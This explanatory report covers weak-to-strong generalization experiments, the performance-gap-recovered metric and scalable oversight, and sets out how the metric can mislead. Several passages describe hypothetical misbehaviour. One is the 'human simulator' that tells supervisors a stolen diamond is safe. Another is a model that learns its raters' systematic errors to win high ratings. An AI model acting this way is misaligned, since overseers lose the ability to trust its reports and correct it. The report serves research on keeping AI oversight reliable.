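# Performance gap recovered: what weak-to-strong experiments say about whether oversight scales

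## The problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of an AI model's ability comes through when a less capable supervisor trains it. Researchers at OpenAI introduced it in December 2023. In their experiments, a small language model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and a much larger model trains on those labels. PGR places the large model's score on a scale from 0, the small model's own score, to 1, the score the large model reaches when trained on correct labels. The small model stands in for people and the large one for future AI systems more capable than people, so PGR bears on whether human supervision will keep working for such systems.

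### Training from human feedback

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict each next word in an enormous body of text. Much of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, and the amount of computation used for it (pretraining compute) is a rough measure of capability. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as questions paired with answers. It takes far less compute than pretraining, and much of its effect is elicitation, which means getting the model to apply knowledge it already has to the task.

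Developers turned language models into assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who introduced PGR in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the procedure as very effective as long as the human evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad.

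The evaluators only have to recognise the better response, not write it, which leaves some room for a model to surpass them. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on the problem, quantified this in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). In experiments with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, the gap between what OpenAI's raters could write and what they could judge was equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute.

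When a model's output is too complex for human raters to judge, their ratings start to contain guesses. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human rater could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, but the reward model would still be trained on the rater's answers.

How close that point is depends on the task and the date. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic judged in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that it had not really arrived. He wrote that some records of model behaviour had become long enough for reviewers to want a model's help, but that humans could still understand everything in them. Leike, by then also at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers were still working "on easy mode". Both were describing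 the models of 2025.

### Two senses of "scalable oversight"

This problem is usually called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, whether by labelling, rewarding or criticising their outputs, with methods that keep working once the models reach roughly human level. Hubinger uses the term just as broadly, for the whole task of extending human oversight to systems smarter than their overseers.

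Other authors reserve "scalable oversight" for methods that improve the supervisor's labels. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that a flaw is easier to see once an opponent has pointed it out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studies debate with weaker language models in place of human judges. In critique, a model lists the faults in a piece of work before a person rates it. In task decomposition, people and models split a hard question into pieces small enough to check. Burns and colleagues use "scalable oversight" for these methods and contrast them with their own approach, which leaves the labels as they are and tries to make the student generalize beyond them. Hase's lecture *Scalable Reward Learning* describes the same contrast as one between "improve our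 evaluation ability" and "just generalize correctly". Ansh Radhakrishnan also distinguishes the two approaches in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), but considers them a single research direction because both aim at good performance on tasks where people struggle to evaluate the labels.

This report uses "scalable oversight" in the broad sense of supervising AI systems well, by any method, on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided.

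Any proposed solution is hard to check because the tasks that need scalable oversight are exactly those on which people struggle to evaluate performance, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, points out. The survey also raises the question of what an overseer should do when a system trained with such oversight appears to be misbehaving, since the system may have gone wrong or may have made a good decision that the overseer can't follow. An experiment on the subject therefore needs a task where somebody knows the right answers but the supervisor doesn't.

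### What a strong model learns from flawed labels

Researchers disagree about what such an experiment should be expected to show.

The optimistic case is that the strong model has already learned the relevant concepts in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has presumably also learned what it means for code to follow a user's instructions. Burns and colleagues reason that the supervisor then doesn't need to teach the model anything new. The labels only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts to use, and labels with some mistakes can do that. Leike gives the example of truthfulness, where people label answers to questions they can handle, with some errors, and hope that the model learns to "say what is true" and applies this to questions nobody can check.

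This presupposes that the model has formed the concept people care about. John Wentworth, in *Alignment By Default* (2020), gives a reason to think it often will. Some concepts, such as "tree", compactly summarise the information about a thing that is relevant to anything far away from it. A system with limited capacity can predict distant events far more efficiently with such summaries than without them, and many different kinds of network should therefore end up using them.

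Pessimists reply that training rewards a model for agreeing with its labels, including the wrong ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes this point about human raters, whose errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A model can learn to predict systematic errors, unlike random ones, so the best available predictor of a rater's answers is a model that has learned the rater's systematic errors too.

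*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its developers train it to answer questions about what is happening there, using answers from people who watch the camera footage. Training might produce a direct translator, which reports what the system itself has worked out about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. If the people labelling the footage never make a mistake, both fit the training data perfectly. If they make even one, the simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. If a thief then steals the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the simulator would report that all is well, which is the answer its supervisors would approve.

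*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between two writers, discusses how a model could understand a task and still be trained toward the wrong goal. The more pessimistic writer expects a model to form something close to the human concept of happiness without any labels. He still expects training on ratings to aim the model at the rating process, because the model is rewarded for high ratings even when they don't reflect happiness. The other writer suspects that enough examples would specify the intended concept in every respect that matters, and asks why a slightly inaccurate version would be a catastrophe. The pessimist replies that slight inaccuracy would be fine if it were slight everywhere, but that in some circumstances human ratings are wildly inaccurate measures of what people want.

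Optimists and pessimists can agree about what the strong model knows and that training pushes it towards the supervisor's labels. They disagree about whether the model more easily learns the task or the supervisor's mistakes, which an experiment can probe. Suppose the supervisor gets 70 per cent of answers right on a task, and the strong model gets 90 per cent after training on correct labels. An optimist expects a strong model trained on the supervisor's labels to score well above 70 per cent and to disagree with the supervisor mainly where the supervisor is wrong. A pessimist expects it to score near 70 per cent and make the same mistakes as the supervisor, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) near 0.

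The optimistic and pessimistic predictions diverge further as the student becomes more capable. On the optimistic view, a better model understands the task better, so it should recover the same share of the gap or more. On the pessimistic view, a better model is also better at predicting its supervisor, so it should copy the supervisor more and recover a smaller share. A single score in the middle of the range is consistent with both views, so the trend matters more.

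A low ratio on easy, well-understood tasks would weaken the optimists' case more than a high one would weaken the pessimists', because *AGI Ruin* also holds that many of the problems of superintelligence will not appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the first detailed proposal for an experiment of this kind, with people as the supervisors, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had probably learned enough from the vast amount of text it was trained on about illnesses and remedies to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. The model seemed to have the ability, but it was hard to draw it out and to know when one had succeeded.

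Cotra wanted tasks with no automatic score. This excluded Go, which programs play far better than people, because winning and losing supply a perfect training signal. For tasks like advice, summaries or translation, she suggested placing the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model and one more capable. The less capable group has to get the model to perform as well as it would under the experts' supervision, without any help from the experts. In one of her examples, software engineers first train a model to write short programs, and then people who can't code try to match the result. In another, supervisors who know English but little or no French try to get a model to translate between the two languages. She expected the non-experts to need help from other models, such as explanations of technical terms or summaries of relevant papers.

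Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic turned this "sandwiching" proposal into a research procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then check whether that confidence was justified, and in the outer loop the researchers revise the supervision method and start again. The aim is a method that works the first time non-experts use it, without experts to correct them, because no one will be able to act as the expert for a superhuman model.

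Their first experiment was a modest version of this. They recruited ten people, five for each of two tests of 100 multiple-choice questions. One test came from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes, too short to read the whole story. They could consult an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help they beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These figures exclude one person from each group who was too skilled to count as a non-expert, scoring far higher unaided than the other four (84 per cent against 57 on MMLU) and higher than the model.

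That leaves four people per test, enough to show that such experiments are feasible but not much more. The researchers' simplifications are a bigger limitation for the present question. Participants talked to the assistant but never trained it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The result is evidence that people can get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it. It doesn't show what a strong model learns from partly wrong labels, because no model was trained on the participants' labels.

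### Replacing the human with a small model

OpenAI's experiment addressed that question directly by replacing the human supervisor with a small model. Leike credits the idea to Collin Burns. The researchers fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels (ground truth), which made it a mediocre but honest supervisor. This weak supervisor then labeled examples it had not seen before, and its answers, including the errors, were the weak labels. A larger model, the strong student, trained only on the weak labels. A second copy of the larger model trained on ground truth, and its score was the strong ceiling against which the student was compared.

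Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their setup resembles sandwiching, with the small model as the non-expert and the ground truth as the expert. Using a small model as the supervisor made the experiment faster and let them run it on any task with known answers and with any pair of models. They used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, a range that no group of human volunteers covers. In most settings the students outscored their supervisors, an effect the paper named weak-to-strong generalization, but they usually stayed well below the ceiling.

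The substitution also narrowed the question. Radhakrishnan notes that a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, is far too weak to take part in a debate or use a critique. With a supervisor that weak, researchers can't test methods that improve the labels and can only measure how well the student learns from them.

The experiment was part of a larger plan at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured to date, and four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, make sure it was trustworthy, and have many copies of it do the rest of the research. People would still have to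 train this automated researcher on work they find hard to judge. The announcement named two ways to do so: giving evaluators AI assistance, and understanding how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. The weak-to-strong paper, the team's first, took the second approach. The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), asked whether a strong model would follow its supervisor's "underlying intent" or just imitate the errors.

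The plan needed weak supervision to work only across a limited capability gap. An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* supposes that the first automated researcher might be at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond its supervisors. Leike uses the same figure in his essay and calls it a rough educated guess. He thought the gap could be bridged, with perhaps one order of magnitude coming from simple training on weak labels, one or two from judging being easier than producing, and the rest from debate and similar methods. The appendix also assumes that pretrained models do not start out with long-term goals of their own and a motive to deceive, and it states that such assumptions need testing.

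Leike had a reservation about relying on generalization at all, because on tasks that nobody can evaluate, developers would be taking a "leap of faith", and a superhuman model would probably recognise when they did. He preferred to use weak-to-strong training alongside other checks, such as comparing a model's claims with those of a copy trained on human labels. In 2026 he still considered supervising superhuman models an unsolved problem. But *Alignment is not solved* lists scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization among the areas where researchers can measure progress, with PGR as the measure, and Leike sees that as a reason to think AI systems could take over some of the research.

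## How the ratio is computed and what it hides

### From a labelled dataset to three scores

For their main experiments, Burns and colleagues converted 22 public language datasets into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice science question, for example, becomes several question-and-answer pairs, and the model judges whether each answer is correct. They balanced the "yes" and "no" cases so that guessing scores about 50 per cent.

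1. Split the training data in half. Items that share a question or a passage go into the same half, so the supervisor doesn't later label near-copies of its own training examples.
2. Train the supervisor on the first half with correct labels.
3. Have the supervisor label the second half. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues kept its probabilities (say, 70 per cent "yes") instead of forcing a definite answer. On chess puzzles they kept only its preferred move.
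4. Train the student on the second half with the supervisor's labels.
5. Train the ceiling model on correct labels, ideally for the same items that the student saw.
6. Score all three models against the correct answers on a test set that none of them trained on.

The ratio follows from the three scores:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose again that the supervisor scores 70 per cent and the ceiling model 90. A student that scores 80 has recovered 10 of the 20 points between them, for a PGR of 0.5, which many papers write as 50 per cent. The PGR is 0 for a student that scores 70 and 1 for one that scores 90.

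The ratio also equals 1 minus the shortfall divided by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, here 1 − 10/20. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines the ratio in terms of error instead of score. The two definitions agree when the score is accuracy, because error is 100 minus accuracy.

A negative PGR normally means the student did worse than its supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had GPT-2 supervise a model with 14 billion parameters on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The supervisor scored 64.9 per cent and the ceiling model 89.9. A student trained with the confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own confident predictions, scored 62.2, for a PGR of −0.11. With a supervisor that scored 78.9 per cent, the same method gave a PGR of 0.33.

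The sign of the PGR is only reliable if the ceiling model beats the supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) contains a mathematical example in which it doesn't, because a large model that starts from random weights fails to learn even from correct labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 70 and the ceiling model scores 65. A student that scores 75 then has a PGR of −1, while a student that scores 60 has a PGR of 2. If the supervisor and the ceiling model score the same, the PGR is undefined.

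### Scores above 1

A student can also outscore the ceiling model. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report an example in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, using Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters as supervisor and student on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. The supervisor scored 74.8 per cent and the ceiling model 80.36. With ordinary training on weak labels, the student scored 75.2, a PGR of 0.07. With their two-stage method, it scored 81.5, a PGR of 1.205.

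In the first stage, the supervisor answers each question ten times, writing out its reasoning, and the researchers keep only the questions on which enough of the answers agree. The strong model trains on those. This filter removes many wrong labels but also many of the hardest questions, so in the second stage the newly trained model answers the discarded questions, and the researchers again keep the consistent answers. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on both sets.

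The student can beat a model trained on correct labels because the measured "ceiling" is the score of one model after one kind of training, not a true upper limit. Burns and colleagues intend it to represent "everything the strong model knows". In the GSM8K experiment, the student benefited from filtering and a second round of labelling, which the ceiling model didn't get.

The supervisor may also know things that the strong model doesn't. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained students in 12 supervisor-student pairings. The students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The researchers concluded that the usual ceiling is too low, because a student could exceed it by combining its own knowledge with its supervisor's.

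Chance and selection may also explain a PGR above 1. On the GSM8K test, the student answered only 15 more of the 1,319 questions correctly than the ceiling model did. Shi and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of filter settings for the two stages, with PGRs from 0.82 to 1.205, and their headline figure is the highest. On MATH, a harder benchmark, their best student from another model family had a PGR of 1.27 on a test of 500 questions but 1.07 on the full test of about 5,000. Another student's PGR fell from 1.20 to 0.99. A PGR slightly above 1 is therefore best read as meaning that the student is about as good as the ceiling model.

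### Equal ratios, unequal shortfalls

An image-recognition experiment in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is small enough to work through in full. The supervisor, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. The students were two DINO networks, which had learned from images without category labels. One used the ResNet-50 architecture and the other used ViT-B/8, which is stronger. The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on top of each. They tested every model on another 10,000 photographs.

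| Student | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | Gain (points) | Shortfall (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 41.5% |

The ViT student is the better classifier and gained almost twice as many points over AlexNet, but its PGR is lower because it had a much larger gap to close. Weak supervision left more of its ability unused. The ViT student is the better choice for someone who needs an accurate classifier, but the more worrying result for someone who wants to know how much ability AlexNet's supervision failed to bring out.

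In that example the lower ratio goes with the larger shortfall, but nearly equal ratios can also go with very different shortfalls. Lang and colleagues trained the same strong model on SciQ, a set of science questions, under two different supervisors. The student reached 77.9 per cent with GPT-2 as supervisor, which scored 64.7, and 88.1 per cent with a stronger supervisor, which scored 83.8. The ceiling was 93.4 in both cases, and the PGRs were almost identical at 0.46 and 0.45. But the student fell 15.5 points short of the ceiling under GPT-2 and only 5.3 points short under the stronger supervisor, a difference that matters if wrong answers do harm.

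### Small gaps magnify noise

Dividing by the gap also magnifies any error in the scores. A one-point error in the student's measured score changes PGR by 1 divided by the gap, which is about 0.03 for a 30-point gap and 0.25 for a 4-point gap. An error of 0.25 is enough to make a mediocre result look good.

Errors of a point are common. A model that gets 80 per cent of questions right has a standard error of about 1.3 points on a test of 1,000 questions. The other two scores are uncertain as well. A one-point overestimate of the ceiling lowers PGR by roughly PGR/gap, and a one-point overestimate of the supervisor lowers it by roughly (1 − PGR)/gap. If all three scores have independent errors of the same size e, the error in the ratio is approximately

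(e / gap) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

At a PGR of 0.5, the errors in all three scores together produce an error in PGR about 1.2 times the error from the student's score alone. With a one-point error in each score and a 4-point gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling, the error in PGR is about 0.31. Scoring all three models on the same questions helps, because an unusually easy test raises all three scores and much of the effect cancels. It doesn't remove variation between training runs, which researchers can only measure by repeating the training.

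Error bars on PGR can therefore be much larger than those on accuracy. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009, which becomes a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. These figures imply a gap of about 21 points, which is large for this research. The PGR error bar is also about the size that the student's error alone would produce if the supervisor and ceiling accuracies were exact.

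The ratio means little when the gap is close to zero. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on several sets of human preferences and found one student with a PGR of 1,537.5 per cent and another with −1,315.4 per cent. A gain of 1.23 points across a gap of 0.08 points would produce the higher figure. Both figures are extreme because the supervisor and the ceiling model were almost equally accurate. They are not flukes of a single run, since the researchers averaged accuracy over three runs before computing the ratio.

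Le and colleagues also tested each student on preference datasets other than the one it had trained on and reported the gains in points. These results differ sharply from the PGRs. The student with the PGR of −1,315.4 per cent beat its supervisor by 5.49 points on one of these datasets, while the student with the PGR of 1,537.5 per cent scored −0.39 on their measure of transfer to another. Even a well-measured PGR describes performance on one test set, usually drawn from the same source as the training data.

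### Choices that change the number

Of the three scores in the ratio, the ceiling leaves the most room to inflate PGR by accident. With a supervisor at 70 and a student at 80, a ceiling of 90 gives a PGR of 0.5. If the researcher trains the ceiling model carelessly and it reaches only 85, PGR rises to 0.67 although the student is no better. The training method alone can change the ceiling by that much. When Burns and colleagues trained the same strong model on correct labels for a selection of their language tasks, linear probes averaged 72 per cent and fine-tuning the whole model averaged 82. A fair comparison gives the ceiling model the same kind of training and as much tuning as the student.

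A method that improves the student can also improve the ceiling model. For their reward-modelling task, Burns and colleagues added a training stage in which the strong model learned to predict the conversation text without seeing which responses people preferred. This improved the student, but it also improved models trained on correct labels. They therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra stage, because the old ceiling would have made the student's improvement look larger. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

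Lang and colleagues' main result lacks that adjustment. Their method trains the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question, and uses its own answer as the label when it probably can. The model learns to make these predictions from questions with correct answers, which the researchers took from ARC, another set of science questions. With the stronger supervisor, the full method raised PGR on SciQ from 0.45 to 0.71, but the extra ARC training by itself raised it to 0.64. Their ceiling is the score of a model trained only on SciQ's correct labels. Some of the apparent improvement in weak supervision may therefore come from the additional correct labels, which might have raised the ceiling too.

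PGR also depends on the type of score used. Burns and colleagues used accuracy on the language tasks. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with openly available models, used ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, regardless of where the model draws the line between yes and no. A student that gives every true statement a probability of 0.4 and every false one 0.2 has a perfect ROC AUC of 1, but if it answers "yes" only above 0.5, its accuracy on a balanced test is 50 per cent. PGRs based on the two scores are therefore not comparable. EleutherAI also had to leave out 4 of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover.

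Researchers then have to combine results across tasks. Burns and colleagues report the median PGR, which limits the effect of outliers. If five tasks have PGRs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 15.4, the last because of a tiny gap, the median is 0.5 and the mean is 3.44. But the median would also stay at 0.5 if the two lowest values fell to −1. Another option is to divide the sum of the gains on all tasks by the sum of the gaps, which gives tasks with large gaps more weight. For the two ImageNet students, this yields 0.46, compared with a mean PGR of 0.50.

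PGR also depends on when the student stops training, which is a less visible choice. A student often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns to reproduce its supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped when the student's agreement with the weak labels peaked on a separate set of examples. EleutherAI also set aside examples with weak labels to decide when to stop. Burns and colleagues would have gotten a PGR 10 percentage points higher on the language tasks if they had stopped when accuracy on the correct answers peaked. They call this "cheating" because someone supervising a superhuman model would have no correct answers to consult. It also slightly overstates the student's accuracy, because it picks the best of many noisy test scores.

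The same problem arises when researchers use correct answers to choose between methods or settings. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against the ground truth many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

### What the model could do before training

PGR compares the student with its supervisor, but not with the student's own score before training. Suppose the supervisor scores 70, the student 80 and the ceiling model 90. The PGR is 0.5 whether training on the weak labels helped or hurt the strong model. If the strong model scored 50 before any training, the weak labels raised its score by 30 points. If it already scored 85 when simply asked the question, training on them lowered its score by 5 points.

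In the chess experiments, the models had seen many games between fairly strong players in pretraining, so they could often find good moves without any training on puzzles. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved before that training. PGR would not show this loss, because a student can lose ability and still beat a very weak supervisor.

Reporting a zero-shot baseline, the strong model's score when it gets only an instruction and no examples, helps show how much the supervisor contributed. This baseline matters most for the largest models. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that most of their models did poorly with instructions alone, while the largest did far better. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models rivalled fine-tuned ones on many tasks. A high PGR for such a model may mean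 mainly that its knowledge was easy to bring out and that the supervisor contributed little.

When some correct labels are available, as they must be if the supervisor learned from them, a second baseline worth reporting is the strong model trained directly on those labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* defines an "outperforming ratio" as the error of this baseline divided by the error of the student trained on weak labels. If the ratio is below 1, direct training would have been more accurate and used fewer resources, however high the PGR.

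## Results on language benchmarks, chess puzzles and reward modelling

In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured PGR on three kinds of task, and later researchers compare their figures with these results. As the student grew, PGR rose on language benchmarks, which is encouraging for weak supervision, but fell on chess puzzles. On the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was low for almost every pair of models.

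The models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute and shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. They had only been pretrained. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are not part of this series, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model from the series with roughly GPT-2's ability. In the simplest version of the experiment, called plain training below, the student learns to reproduce the weak labels.

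### Language benchmarks

The 22 language datasets cover subjects including ethics, common sense, sentiment and natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another). Under plain training, the median PGR across these tasks was more than 20 per cent, even when students had many orders of magnitude more compute than their supervisors. For the largest students, the median was often more than 50 per cent. Better supervisors and larger students both raised PGR.

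The rise in PGR with student size on these tasks is stronger evidence than it may seem, because a larger student has to gain more points just to match a smaller one's PGR. Its ceiling is higher, so the gap between that ceiling and the same supervisor's performance is wider.

Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4, as the student, typically recovered about half of the performance gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When the labels came from the smallest model in the study, GPT-4 recovered a median of about 25 per cent.

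Weak labels also worked without fine-tuning. On seven of the tasks, the researchers put five examples labelled by the weak supervisor into the strong model's prompt. Small students did poorly with this method, but the largest did at least as well as they did after plain fine-tuning. Students again did better when their supervisor was better.

Results vary widely among the individual datasets behind the medians. Burns and colleagues replaced the datasets' names with numbers on their plots for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell which subjects had good results. Later work with open models gives a better idea of the spread.

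### The confidence loss

Plain training rewards the student for matching every weak label, including the wrong ones. The confidence loss also rewards it for standing by its own answer. For a yes-or-no question x, the loss is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), h(x))

Here f(x) is the probability that the student gives to "yes", w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and h(x) is the student's current answer converted to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. The weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single target, (1 − α) × w(x) + α × h(x).

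Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3, and so towards "no". With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which slightly reinforces the student's "yes".

Burns and colleagues started α, the weight on the student's own answers, at zero and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore mostly follows the weak labels early in training, and its own answers gain influence once it has begun to learn the task.

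They also chose a separate cut-off for each batch of training examples, instead of a fixed 0.5, when turning the student's probabilities into firm answers, so that exactly half of the batch counted as "yes". This made little difference for most model pairs and datasets but helped considerably in a few. The method relies on knowing that half of the correct answers are "yes", and it is practical only when there are few possible answers. The loss in this form therefore doesn't carry over to tasks where the model writes free text.

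The confidence loss had its largest effect when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. With the smallest supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. GPT-4 also recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor, and OpenAI's summary of the work places the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in performance. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap.

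Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain training. The loss also helped little, or made results worse, when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. The 80 per cent figure therefore comes from very favourable conditions: the largest student, balanced yes-or-no questions, and a method that works best when the student is much larger than its supervisor.

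Most of the alternatives to plain training that Burns and colleagues tried did not consistently beat it. They penalised large weights, restricted how far fine-tuning could change the model, trained the student to give consistent answers to rephrased questions, and averaged the model's weights during training. They also tried to remove wrong labels by keeping only the 5 to 20 per cent of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when only about 60 per cent of the labels were correct, but was no longer useful once 70 to 80 per cent were. They did not tune these methods carefully, so the negative results are tentative.

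### Chess puzzles

The chess task uses puzzles from Lichess. The model reads the moves that led to a position and has to write the first move of the solution, rather than choose between "yes" and "no". Each supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions and then labelled another 50,000 for the student. The test set contained 5,000 more.

PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose substantially as the supervisor improved, and could exceed 40 per cent when the gap between supervisor and student was small. But for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language benchmarks it rose.

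PGR can fall even when larger students solve as many puzzles as smaller ones. Under the smallest supervisors, students of all sizes reached about the same accuracy, while the ceiling rose with student size. As an invented example, suppose the supervisor solves 20 per cent of the puzzles and every student solves 26 per cent. PGR is then 30 per cent for a student with a ceiling of 40 per cent, and 10 per cent for one with a ceiling of 80 per cent.

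Constant accuracy is still a poor result for the larger models, because zero-shot accuracy rose with model size. Some students with much weaker supervisors therefore ended up below their own zero-shot score, because the supervisor's moves had replaced better ones that the students would have produced on their own.

In chess, even a supervisor that never made a mistake would have brought out little extra ability on hard puzzles if it had labelled only easy ones. In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. Lichess rates its puzzles on the Elo scale used for chess players, and the researchers set the upper limit for training at various points between 800 and 1300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as with no puzzle training, or slightly worse.

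#### Bootstrapping

Since PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large jump with several small steps. The weakest model labelled puzzles to train a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. Each chain had two intermediate models between the original supervisor and the final student, with three rounds of training, each on a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

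This improved PGR over plain training, especially for the largest students. Accuracy also kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off under plain training.

A chain can do well even when each step is imperfect. Suppose the supervisor solves 20 per cent of puzzles, the three larger models have ceilings of 40, 60 and 80 per cent, and each step recovers half of its gap. The first student then solves 30 per cent, the second 45 and the third 62.5, so the chain recovers 71 per cent of the gap between 20 and 80.

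On the language tasks, however, bootstrapping gave only small improvements in preliminary experiments, and on reward modelling it gave none. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, the researchers conjecture that it helped in chess because chess was the only setting where PGR fell as the gap widened. That can't be the full explanation. In the calculation above, the later students have better supervisors, so the chain beats a direct jump even if the direct jump also recovers half of its gap. If bootstrapping doesn't help, the later steps must recover a smaller share of their gaps than a direct jump would. One possible reason is that the intermediate models have learned some of the original supervisor's errors and pass them on.

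### ChatGPT preference data

Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants. Each example contains a conversation and two possible replies. The reward model scores both, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one reply to the other. Human raters' choices are the ground truth. Burns and colleagues used a private mixture of datasets from the training of ChatGPT's reward models. They didn't use the students' scores to train an assistant.

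Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. Even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute, PGR almost never exceeded 20 per cent. Unlike in chess, PGR did not fall as the gap widened, but it was already too low to fall much.

The gaps were modest, with accuracies on the researchers' plot ranging from about 60 to 72 per cent (chance is 50 per cent). Even if the supervisor were at the bottom of that range and the ceiling at the top, a PGR of 10 per cent would mean a gain of only 1.2 percentage points.

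OpenAI reports that the confidence loss did not work on this data, but that generative fine-tuning, the extra training stage on the text of the conversations, did. The researchers included the worst-rated replies as well as the best, hoping that practice on relevant text would make the distinction between good and bad replies more prominent in the model. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, to roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

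This gain may not come entirely from better use of weak supervision. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the student could have learned from better text than its supervisor could write.

PGR reached 30 to 40 per cent only when the researchers used generative fine-tuning and also used the correct labels to decide when to stop training. Using the labels this way, a form of "cheating", raised PGR by around 5 points even without the fine-tuning. The 30 to 40 per cent figure therefore indicates only what a better stopping rule might achieve.

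### Replications with open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The supervisor has 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable values in a network, and the student has 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left a gap to recover. OpenAI's language models all came from one family, so this result shows that the basic effect also holds when the student and supervisor come from different developers.

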